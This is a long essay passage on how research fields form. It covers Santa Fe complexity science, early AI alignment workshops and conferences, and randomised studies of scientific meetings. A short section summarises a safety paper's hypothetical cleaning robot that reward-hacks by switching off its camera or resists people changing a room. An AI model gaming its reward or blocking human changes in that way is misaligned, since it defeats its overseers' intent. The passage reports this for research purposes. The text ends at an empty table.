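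Experimenters in Chicago found that a real sandpile mostly swung between stillness and very large avalanches, though Bak said other experiments supported him. Crutchfield's objection applies either way. Many unrelated things follow a bell curve, and nobody supposes they have the same cause. Two systems that share a statistical pattern may work in completely different ways, so a useful theory also has to describe the mechanism.

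Herbert Simon, who had helped to write the Logic Theorist, expected "a bust on the notion of unification". Rolf Landauer, one of the organisers at Endicott House, said that people at Santa Fe were looking for a magic criterion that did not exist. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist on the institute's own board, complained that researchers treated a simulation as an explanation as soon as they noticed that it looked like something in nature. His criticism also applies to the artificial stock market, since many kinds of program could produce prices that rise and crash.

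### The institute's replies

Arthur answered Horgan by saying that journalists were responsible for 90 per cent of the exaggeration. This is hard to accept, because Holland had said in a public lecture that the same general principles governed economies, embryos and immune systems, and that these principles pointed to ways of solving their problems. Holland was at least candid about how far the work had got. "At this point, we are making guesses," he told another audience in 1994, but he added that most of his colleagues thought a science was there.

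Other members defended the institute without claiming that it would find a unified theory of complex systems. Mitchell did not know what such a theory would mean. Philip Anderson believed that some principles, such as those of statistical mechanics, apply very widely, but warned against expecting a principle that works at one level to work at every level. Gell-Mann saw no need for a new force of nature to explain complexity, but still thought there was a lot to learn about complex systems. Horgan had already argued that without its unifying vision the institute was just another place where people used computers to work on problems in their own fields.

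According to Li Vigni, the article had a huge effect. The institute officially dropped the search for a general theory, some people had to leave, and members turned to narrower theories on subjects such as animal metabolism, contagion and the growth of cities. Its leaders began to encourage work with experimenters, and in 1996 they gave special consideration to applicants for research posts who planned to collect data elsewhere. By the end of the decade the institute's bulletin described complexity more as a "way of thinking" than as a discipline. The article probably hastened these changes more than it caused them, since Horgan's sharpest quotations came from people who already worked at the institute or sat on its board.

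### Sixty institutes and few degrees

Santa Fe's example spread widely. Li Vigni counts just over sixty complex-systems institutes around the world, using a list that Wolfram had published earlier, although Wolfram wrote in 2019 that there were hundreds. The number grew from about ten in 1994, ten years after the founding workshops, to about forty in 2005 and about sixty in 2010. Some have since closed. More than a thousand students attended the Santa Fe Institute's summer schools between 1988 and 2010, and several went on to work at similar centres abroad. The founders' lack of money may even have helped, because anyone with an office, a few computers and a budget for visitors could copy the institute they ended up with.

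Santa Fe was responsible for only part of this growth. Physicists at some of these centres had studied complexity since the 1970s and had little interest in the institute. Wolfram opened his own centre at the University of Illinois, with a journal, in the summer of 1986, when the Santa Fe Institute's budget was still under $100,000. The number of centres doubled between 2001 and 2005, which Li Vigni attributes mainly to a boom in network research. Heylighen (1993) objects that popular books on complexity ignore cybernetics and so make it seem that serious work began in the 1980s.

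Twenty years after the workshops, complexity research had most of the signs of a lasting field, including a common name, conferences, journals and public funding. The European Commission gave it more than €100 million between 2004 and 2015. But it had very few doctoral programmes. Li Vigni interviewed 115 complexity scientists, and only six still wanted to make the field a discipline. Most kept their posts in physics, biology or geography and came to complexity institutes to meet people and borrow methods. One German biophysicist recalled colleagues refusing to put "complexity" in a project's title because the word was "too oversold".

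That arrangement suits established scientists better than young ones. A physicist who spends several years modelling societies may later have to persuade a physics department that the work contains enough physics, and there are few complexity departments to apply to instead. The founders had planned a university that would train such people and award them doctorates, but they never raised the money for it.

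## Meetings that tried to found AI alignment research, 2012–2026

The people who tried to found AI alignment research held two kinds of meeting. From 2012 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, invited a few mathematicians and programmers at a time to work on the logic of idealised reasoners. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded the year before, brought 79 people to Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI. Ten days after the meeting ended, the institute announced a gift of $10 million.

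### Small workshops on logic

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI, under a different name, in 2000. Yudkowsky wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because he assumed a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He soon decided this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on how to give such a machine good goals.

The earliest meeting in MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list on its website, had only four participants: Yudkowsky, two Google employees and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley. They spent a week in November 2012 on the limits of what a logical system can express about itself. Twelve people came to the second workshop, which lasted three weeks in April 2013, and MIRI held about two dozen more by July 2018. Most of these lasted between two days and a week and had 8 to 13 participants, many of them regulars.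 In 2015 MIRI also ran six three-day workshops to introduce newcomers to its technical agenda. They covered three topics:

- **Decision theory.** A program's code determines what it will do. How should it reason about what would happen if it did something else?
- **Logical uncertainty.** How confident should a reasoner be in a mathematical statement that it has not yet proved or disproved?
- **Vingean reflection.** How can a system trust a successor that is more capable than itself, when it can't predict what the successor will do? (The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge.)

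Researchers call this kind of work agent foundations. Its problems are abstract but mathematical, so the participants could usually tell whether someone had solved one, which the Macy group could rarely do with its own problems.

### Two programs that can read each other

One result from the April 2013 workshop concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one more point. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have had 2 each if both had cooperated.

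Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. In the 1980s two researchers independently proposed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Nobody can exploit it, but if someone adds a comment to one copy, the two programs will defect against each other. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent will do, but if the opponent does the same, neither ever finishes.

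*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that avoids both problems. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, using the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. When two FairBots play each other, the outcome is hard to guess because each one's choice depends on the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent.

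The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It states that if a formal system (a set of axioms and rules for proving things from them) can prove the sentence "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", then the system can also prove *P* itself. A reliable system therefore can't prove that sentence for every *P*, even though it seems that it should. If it could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1.

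The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself: "If *S* has a proof, then *P* is true."

1. Suppose *S* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *S* has one. Putting this together with *S* gives a proof of *P*.
2. The system can follow the reasoning in step 1, so it can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *P* has a proof".
3. By assumption, it can also prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true". Together these give "if *S* has a proof, then *P* is true".
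4. But that sentence is *S*. The system has therefore proved *S*, and by step 1 it can prove *P*.

To apply this to two FairBots, let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does. The first cooperates if it finds a proof of *B*, and the second if it finds a proof of *A*. If there is a proof of "*A* and *B*", then each half has a proof, so both programs cooperate and "*A* and *B*" is true. The system can prove this implication by examining the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "*A* and *B*". Each program eventually finds this proof and cooperates.

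The outcome depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. If each one cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, the same argument, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", shows that both will defect.

FairBots also cooperate if they are written in different programming languages, and they still cooperate if they stop searching for a proof after a fixed number of steps, as long as the limit is high enough. But FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, though it could get 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

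Other people could copy and extend this work, as they can with one of Kuhn's exemplars. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) adapts Löb's theorem to programs with limited computing power, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) continues this research. FairBot still appears in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). The workshop deserves only part of the credit, though, because Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who did not attend, had already proved in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate. The participants extended his idea and earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire, who was at the workshop.

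It is also an exemplar mainly for logicians and game theorists. Nobody knows how to prove much about how a modern neural network will behave from its billions of parameters.

Löb's theorem, which helps FairBots cooperate, creates a difficulty for Vingean reflection. Suppose an AI system is designing a successor that acts only after proving that an action is safe. Ideally, the first system would prove in advance that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, the theorem allows this only for actions that the first system can already prove safe, so the first system gains nothing from a more capable successor. Participants at several workshops in 2012 and 2013 made partial progress on this "Löbian obstacle".

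### Betting on mathematics

In 2016 MIRI's researchers published *Logical Induction*, a theory of logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can't describe someone who knows the definition of π but not its quadrillionth digit. *Logical Induction* describes an algorithm that gives every mathematical statement a probability and improves these probabilities as it runs.

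*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the theory with an imaginary stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at prices equal to the probabilities it assigns. The reasoner succeeds if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits.

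Suppose the reasoner gives a probability of 30 per cent to each of many claims that some distant digit of π is a 7. About one in ten of these claims will be true. A trader who keeps selling shares to the reasoner at 30 cents will pay out 10 cents a share on average and keep 20. To stop losing money, the reasoner has to lower its price to about 10 cents, which is the sensible probability for someone who can't calculate the digit. Surprisingly, this one test implies many other good properties, including accurate beliefs about the reasoner's own beliefs. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

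The workshops probably contributed to this result mainly by finding researchers. Four of the five researchers who signed the 2017 paper for MIRI had attended its workshops between 2013 and 2015, when three were at universities and one was at Google. MIRI's *2016 Summer Program Recap* also credits a 2015 summer programme with finding one full-time and two part-time researchers. In Mullins's terms, MIRI had turned a network into a small cluster.

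### MIRI changes its strategy

In 2017, MIRI moved much of its effort to new research, mostly kept secret, on building AI without the usual methods of machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit data. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had "largely failed". He was describing the 2017 project, though people sometimes read his statement as a verdict on agent foundations. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. But he thought the project was moving too slowly, since other people might build very powerful AI before anyone knew how to align it.

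Secrecy may have done more damage than any shortage of money. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, although some of that went on moving staff during the pandemic. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, had given it $4.38 million that year. But the project's results were confidential by default, so nobody outside MIRI could continue work on its problems in the way that researchers elsewhere could extend FairBot after reading about it.

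Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale. One MIRI programme, infra-Bayesianism, studied how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration may be false. But in 2023 MIRI's leaders made policy and public communication their priorities, because they no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. MIRI (2024) referred to its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions". Abram Demski, who had first attended a workshop in July 2013, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team. For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to spread its warnings about superintelligence and work out how governments could halt its development.

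The workshops had supplied people to a single employer, MIRI, and when it changed its mind, those people had no university department to go to. This doesn't show that the mathematics was wrong or that the workshops were badly run. MIRI's staff still thought well of small retreats in 2020, because they had noticed that a few days away often led to unusually productive conversations. They were considering moving out of the San Francisco area to somewhere that might have the same effect all year.

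### Three days in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute wanted to reach the people building AI. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of the AI company DeepMind on the organising committee, along with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The guests included Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano also came, so the two kinds of meeting had some attendees in common.

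Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, paid for the conference. No journalists attended, and participants could not repeat what anyone said without permission. Alignment was only one of several subjects on the programme, which had half-day sessions on economics, on how and when someone might create human-level AI, on whether AI might rapidly improve itself, and on law. On both full days, participants spent two hours on the beach after lunch, in discussion groups or playing.

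After the conference, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 scientists among the first signatories on 11 January, including DeepMind's founders and the president of the main American association for AI. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives a total of more than 8,600 signatories by the end of the year. The letter was easy to sign because it asked for research without requiring anyone to believe that AI was about to become dangerous.

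A research priorities document accompanied the letter. For the near term, it covered economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. It divided the technical work into verification (whether engineers built the system correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security against attack, and control (whether people can still correct the system once it is running). These headings would suit almost any kind of engineering, which made them acceptable to researchers who had never thought about superintelligence, but they gave less guidance on how to start work than MIRI's problems did.

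Musk's gift came on 15 January. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk was already worried about AI and might have given money anyway, but by his own account the researchers' support helped persuade him. The conference was cheap. The institute spent $2.9 million in 2015, about 5 per cent of it ($145,000) on conferences, mainly this one.

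### Who received the money

Nearly 300 people or groups applied for grants, requesting about $105 million in total. The Future of Life Institute announced 37 awards in July 2015. Its annual report gives the total awarded as $7.1 million, but *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later page by the institute, gives $6.5 million. The individual awards listed in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million.

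The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. Russell received about $343,000 to study how machines could learn human values. MIRI received $250,000 for work on superintelligence and $49,000 for a forecasting project, and Christiano received $50,000. Other grants funded research on autonomous weapons, financial markets and the economics of AI, and four were for conferences or education.

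Musk's money alone would not have covered all of these. The institute had set aside $6 million of it for this round, to spend at $2 million a year. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff thought many good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and did not want to discourage the first mainstream academics who had applied for money to work on AI safety.

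GiveWell also reports that reviewers favoured proposals under $100,000 and that the institute told the finalists this. Some strong applicants from leading universities then withdrew, possibly because such a small grant was not worth the paperwork. This may be one reason the grants included relatively little work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which produced nearly all the leading AI systems of the next decade.

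Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after a year and a half. The institute credited the programme with 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grant recipients had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the programme before joining Open Philanthropy, thought that four projects were especially likely to help the field grow and that nine others were promising. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work without them. The reviewers had also become more worried that some academics would relabel their existing research as AI safety without changing it. If some did, the number of papers overstates how much new work the grants paid for.

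One grant supported a workshop on reliable machine learning that Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford student, ran at a major conference in 2016. A second workshop that year, at the conference then called NIPS, had 29 papers, according to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. Young researchers could now publish on safety at the meetings where they would look for jobs. The National Science Foundation also included language like the institute's in a call for proposals, after one of its programme directors contacted Russell. Open Philanthropy believed the director did so partly because of the open letter.

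The institute saved $4 million of Musk's gift for later. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) reports a second round of ten grants, this time specifically for research on AI that could match people at most tasks.

### Concrete problems

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of problems that machine-learning researchers could start on at once. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrate all five with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

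| Problem | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Its reward is for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask about every object, and throws away someone's phone |
| Safe exploration | It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
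| Distributional shift | Habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory |

Side effects show why these problems are harder than they look. The designer can penalise the robot for breaking a vase but can't list everything else it might damage. A penalty for any change to the room would give the robot a reason to stop people from changing it too. The designer could instead penalise only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had stood still. But a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying something heavy may cause an accident. The comparison also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan could count as either constant or always changing.

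Amodei and colleagues also suggested experiments, such as training a speech-recognition system on clear speech and testing whether it can detect when it is likely to be wrong about noisy or accented speech. A graduate student could begin this experiment without accepting any theory of superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues contrasted their approach with MIRI's, which they called more philosophical and less concerned with modern machine learning.

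Both kinds of meeting nevertheless contributed to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Two of its authors, Christiano and Steinhardt, had attended MIRI's three-week workshop in 2013 and the Puerto Rico meeting, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's work on the paper. Dario Amodei, the first author, had helped choose which grant proposals to fund. But two of the authors had already written informal essays about AI safety, which they drew on, and much of the paper reviews older research on accidents in machine learning. The meetings and grants may have brought the paper forward by a year or two, but something like it would probably have appeared anyway.

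Other researchers soon took up the problems. MIRI held four workshops on machine learning in 2016 and 2017 that drew questions from the paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases and looks for difficulties that the original definitions miss. Scalable oversight has become its own research area. In January 2026 a major AI conference had a session on the safety, oversight and governance of advanced AI, and AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025) lists a talk there on data for testing whether an overseer can spot flawed reasoning.

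### Ninety per cent at Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute took more than 100 people to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, to see whether they shared a view of how people should develop AI. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how they arrived at a list of principles. Before the conference, the organisers collected proposals from earlier reports, combined those that overlapped, and asked the participants for changes. Small groups then rewrote the principles on site, sometimes producing competing versions. The organisers surveyed everyone and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

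Under that threshold, any 11 people in a group of 100 could block a principle, so the ones that survived tended to be general. One is that designers should give highly autonomous systems goals and behaviour that reliably "align with human values", but it doesn't specify how, or whose values. Even supporters read the principles differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed them, agreed with the principle that people should not make strong assumptions about the limits of future AI, but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He thought unemployment and terrorism were more urgent.

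The biologists in 1975 had voted on specific rules that their main American funder could enforce. The AI researchers had no proposals that specific to vote on and no funder with that power. Their principles made concern about AI more respectable and gave later policymakers some language to use, but gave researchers little guidance on what to work on.

### Conferences since 2024

Alignment theory researchers started their own conference in the year MIRI closed its team. *Announcing ILIAD* invited more than 100 people to Berkeley in August 2024. The subjects ranged from agent foundations to singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study what neural networks learn. Speakers included Scott Garrabrant, who had led the work on logical induction, and James Crutchfield, one of the Santa Fe researchers who could not confirm the "edge of chaos". A smaller conference on agent foundations met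 at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2025.

ILIAD met again in August 2025, and *Announcing ILIADIII: AENEID* announced a meeting for August 2026. The organisers' target was 150 to 200 people, though actual attendance may have differed. Participants propose and lead many of the sessions. Tickets are free, and people who need help with travel can apply for it, so the conference depends on donors. The Iliad Project, the non-profit that runs it, also holds other events on alignment theory.

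Newcomers can also start with much smaller meetings. Ament organised a weekend at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 15 people, ten of them undergraduates, to work on open problems in alignment theory. The problems came from a research programme's application form, which had received only about 15 answers, so the weekend may have roughly doubled the number of people who had worked on them seriously in the past year. But some participants complained that the problems were too narrow to let them pursue what interested them. Narrow problems are easier for newcomers to start on but leave less room for their own ideas.

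Meetings on the alignment of machine-learning systems have grown larger. FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, runs the Alignment Workshops. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) reports 160 attendees from universities, companies, government and charities. More than 200 people came to the London workshop in March 2026, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. The subjects there included interpretability (finding out what happens inside a neural network), scalable oversight and methods of testing. Another workshop that year, in Seoul, was off the record by default. That can make it easier for people from rival companies to talk, but it makes it harder to find out whether the talks changed anyone's research.

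Lists of problems have grown too. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey led by Usman Anwar, sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus divides the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them in use. Like the Puerto Rico document, it lists what needs doing, and researchers who disagree about the best method can all find their own work in it.

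### Have two fields formed?

It is too soon to check either kind of research twenty years on, but both are now more than ten years old.

| Sign of a lasting field | Agent foundations | Alignment of machine-learning systems |
|---|---|---|
| Common name | Yes | Yes, though "AI safety" overlaps with it |
| Outsiders work on its problems | Some, including game theorists and logicians | Many |
| Regular meetings | ILIAD, each summer since 2024 | The Alignment Workshops, and sessions at large AI conferences |
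| Paid posts and training | Few, and fewer since MIRI closed its team | AI companies, universities and research institutes |
| Regular funding | Mostly charitable donors | Companies, charities and governments |

Alignment of machine-learning systems has all five signs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay people to work on it, and in July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, with companies among its partners. Agent foundations has a name and research problems that persisted after it lost its main employer, but a young mathematician has few places to apply to work on them. Dovetail, a research group in the area, notes that people often call it pre-paradigmatic but largely agree on which problems a paradigm should solve.

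### How much the meetings mattered

There is a strong case that the Puerto Rico conference led to the field's first years of growth. The institute issued the first formal call for proposals in AI safety, with money that Musk gave partly because of the letter, and helped make the subject acceptable at mainstream conferences. The conference also connected people who stayed in the field. Victoria Krakovna, one of the local organisers, was working at Google DeepMind when she helped plan the 2026 London workshop.

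Progress in AI better explains most of the later growth. Amodei and colleagues gave three reasons why the problems they described were becoming more important: the promise of reinforcement learning (training by reward), the growing complexity of AI systems and their surroundings, and the trend towards machines acting on their own. Some of the problems made sense only for systems trained by reward. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies with millions of users also needed their systems to follow instructions and avoid embarrassing or dangerous answers. This gave them a commercial reason to pay for some alignment research, just as buyers of large programs had a reason to pay for research on software engineering.

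The 2015 grants support the same conclusion. They funded relatively little deep learning work, but alignment research later grew fastest in that area. If the grants had been the main cause of the field's growth, it would probably include more of the work they funded on logical verification and planning.

Agent foundations researchers held far more workshops in the 2010s than the Future of Life Institute did, and they produced results that others could build on. MIRI spent more in 2020 than the Future of Life Institute awarded in its first round of grants, although much of that money did not go to agent foundations. But better neural networks created little demand for theorems about idealised reasoners, and the subject stayed small. The comparison is rough, because the two groups also differed in how famous their supporters were and how easily a machine-learning student could join in.

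The Puerto Rico meeting may also have affected the progress of AI itself. Two guests, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, helped found OpenAI in December 2015. OpenAI became one of the main employers of alignment researchers and one of the companies advancing AI fastest. They might well have founded it without the conference, since concern about AI and competition with Google were already bringing such people together.

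## What studies of many meetings and fields have measured

MIRI's workshops and the Puerto Rico conference had different subjects, guests and funders, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. Some economists and sociologists who study science avoid this problem by choosing at random who meets whom, or by finding cases where chance decided it, and then counting the collaborations that follow.

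### Ninety minutes at Harvard

In early 2012 Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 in small grants for new medical uses of imaging. Each application had to include at least one person who had attended one of three evening meetings. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) used these meetings for *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomly assigning 402 participants to 12 rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked round and talked to them, and then the two halves swapped.

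Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details from all three nights, so people in different rooms had much the same information on paper. Among pairs who came on the same night, 0.28 per cent of those who shared a room applied for a grant together, about 75 per cent more than the 0.16 per cent of those in different rooms.

Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about eleven would have done so anyway, so the experiment produced only about eight extra pairs, or two for every three rooms. With so few pairs, the estimate is very imprecise, and Boudreau and colleagues give a range of 4 to 112 per cent for the increase. Reviewers scored the applications from same-room pairs no higher than other applications.

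Sharing a room mostly helped people who already worked on similar subjects. Of the 19 pairs who shared a room, 11 worked in the same clinical area, compared with 9 of the 33 pairs from different rooms. Pairs who had published together before were almost 12 percentage points more likely to apply together, roughly a hundred times the effect of sharing a room.

Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed the same scientists' publications for six years and had data from electronic badges that recorded who had talked to whom. By their estimate, pairs who talked and had some shared interests wrote 1.2 more papers together. That seems too large to be an average for ordinary pairs, since any two members of the medical faculty have only about a 0.06 per cent chance of publishing together in a given year. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size.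 Pairs from the same field wrote fewer papers together and cited each other less, which Lane and colleagues attributed to competition.

### A five-day workshop

Founding workshops usually last longer than ninety minutes. In *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention*, Hawk, Murphy and colleagues (2023) tested a closer match, the "Innovation Lab", a five-day residential meeting where people from different disciplines form teams and write research proposals on a single problem. They chose 95 early-career medical researchers and randomly assigned about half to one of two Labs, one on opioid misuse and the other on lasting lifestyle changes. The rest carried on as usual.

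The Labs worked by the standards organisers normally use. The 43 attendees formed 12 teams, seven of which applied for and received a few thousand dollars to continue. On the last day, 77 per cent of those who gave feedback agreed that the Lab had met its goal of forming new collaborations, but they were less enthusiastic a year later.

The Lab looks much less effective when its participants are compared with a control group of people who did not attend. Hawk and colleagues counted each person's co-authors in the 18 months before the Lab and the 18 months after it, and the number grew by about the same amount in both groups. The Lab group reported submitting more grant applications, but this result depends on counting everyone who did not answer as having submitted none, and more of the control group had stopped answering. Among people with complete records, there was no clear difference.

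The trial was too small to detect a modest effect, 21 months may be too soon for a new team to publish, and the participants were already keen collaborators. But the result is still a good reason to distrust reports that only count the teams formed at a workshop, because a team may dissolve soon afterwards, and its members might have found other partners without the workshop.

### A hurricane in New Orleans

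*Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used the cancellation of the American Political Science Association's 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans to estimate how many collaborations a conference creates. The organisers cancelled the meeting because of Hurricane Isaac less than 48 hours before it was due to open. They had already published the programme, so researchers could look up who would have been there.

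Political scientists might have collaborated less that year for other reasons, so the three economists compared the cancelled meeting with a similar one in the Midwest, held as usual in April. Suppose the share of participants who later write with another participant falls from 17 to 14 per cent at the cancelled meeting and from 15 to 14 per cent at the other. The general trend would account for one point of the three-point fall, and the cancellation for the other two. The economists used the programmes of both meetings from 2009 to 2012, which named 17,467 people, and estimated that the cancellation lowered the actual share by 2.4 percentage points, so about 16 per cent fewer people went on to write with someone else on the programme. A simpler calculation suggests that the storm prevented about 76 partnerships at a meeting with some 4,200 people on its programme.

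The missing partnerships were mainly between people at different universities, and many were between people working on the same theme. Being due to appear in the same session made no detectable difference. This may be because most people at a panel session sit and listen, while the Harvard participants had to talk to one another.

Campos and colleagues found no clear change in the total number of papers the political scientists published. Some may have found other co-authors, though the figures are too uncertain to be sure. Missing the conference seems to have affected whom people worked with more than how much they produced. Changing whom people work with may not justify several thousand journeys to an ordinary conference, but it might satisfy the founder of a new field, because a founding workshop is meant to move people from their old problems and partners to new ones.

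Conferences may also improve the work people bring to them. De Leon and McQuillin (2016) examined about 31,000 papers in an earlier study of the same cancellation, *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*. They estimated that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within two years by five percentage points. They think this happened mostly because authors improved their papers while preparing to present them and after hearing criticism. Publicity seems to explain more of the 15 to 17 extra downloads each paper received, and newcomers gained most from it.

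### Small groups, online and in person

The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American non-profit that funds research, runs meetings called Scialogs that are about the size of a founding workshop. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) describes them as three-day events for around 50 early-career scientists and ten senior ones. The organisers assign people to discussion groups of eight to ten and to smaller groups. At the end, participants write joint proposals, some of which receive funding. The organisers also record how well everyone knew one another beforehand, which few conferences do.

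Emma Zajdela and her colleagues used these records to test a mathematical model of how scientists form teams. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Are conferences worth the time and money* (2022), organisers' session assignments helped predict who would collaborate, both in person and online. Organisers can therefore probably influence which teams form by choosing whom to put in the same session.

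Later work compared Scialogs with physics meetings of about 10,000 people. Research Corporation for Science Advancement (2025) reports that online and in-person meetings of the same size were about equally good at forming teams, and that Scialogs were much better at it than the physics meetings. Zajdela also stressed conversations among three or four people. Nobody in the Harvard experiment met online, so the online result is a useful check on that experiment, which is often taken as evidence for meeting face to face.

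The comparison between small and large meetings is harder to interpret. Scialog participants are invited, are assigned partners to talk to, and can win money by forming a team. A physicist at a meeting of 10,000 has none of these advantages, so the money or the assigned groups might explain much of the small meetings' success.

Most of these studies also count pairs of people, which can hide whether a meeting produced larger teams or only separate partnerships. A team of three and three separate partnerships each produce three pairs. Zajdela and Landry (2026) point out that records of pairs can't distinguish groups of different sizes, and recommend recording whole groups. Eight extra pairs at Harvard could in principle mean eight separate partnerships or a few larger, overlapping teams.

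### Retreats and strong feelings

Counting co-authors also gives little information about what happens inside a group that lasts. *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes specialties as typically forming in a sequence close to Mullins's stages. Researchers begin to talk often, then gradually agree on problems, definitions and techniques. At the centre is often a "coherent group", a small circle of people who work together intensely and care a great deal about the work. Some of these groups have deliberately gone somewhere remote. The phage group went to the Anza desert in California, and the quantum physicists around Niels Bohr went rock climbing.

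Parker and Hackett studied the Resilience Alliance over many years for a 2012 article on "hot spots and hot moments" in science. The alliance is a network of ecologists and social scientists who study how much change an ecosystem or a society can absorb before it becomes something different. Its members held short, intense meetings in isolated places. Parker and Hackett concluded that the trust and excitement these meetings produced helped people to offer unfinished ideas and kept the wider movement going.

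The same closeness caused difficulties later. Outsiders were sceptical of the group, and strong loyalties inside it made scepticism harder to handle. The movement needed new and different people to grow, but each addition threatened the intimacy that had made the early meetings so productive. The study covers a single successful group, so it can't show that isolation generally helps. It does suggest that the Innovation Labs had so little lasting effect partly because their participants had one week, while the Alliance's members kept meeting for years.

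### How long fields take

New collaborations do not necessarily lead to new fields. Two doctors who meet beside a poster may work together for a decade without anyone else taking up their problem, and none of the experiments followed people for more than six years. Nobody is likely to run an equivalent experiment on fields, because it would require too many workshops. Suppose 1 per cent of workshops start a new field and some feature, such as a written list of problems, doubles the chance. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 2,300 workshops with the feature and 2,300 without it to detect the difference reliably, and would then have to wait twenty years for the results.

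The alternative is to compare histories. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment did this for ten technological fields in a study for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing good as effectively as possible. They built a timeline for each field, wrote a page or two on what had caused what, and then judged when, if ever, the field became self-sustaining. Their short accounts are in Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*. Eight of the ten fields got that far:

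| Field | Year established | What happened |
|---|---|---|
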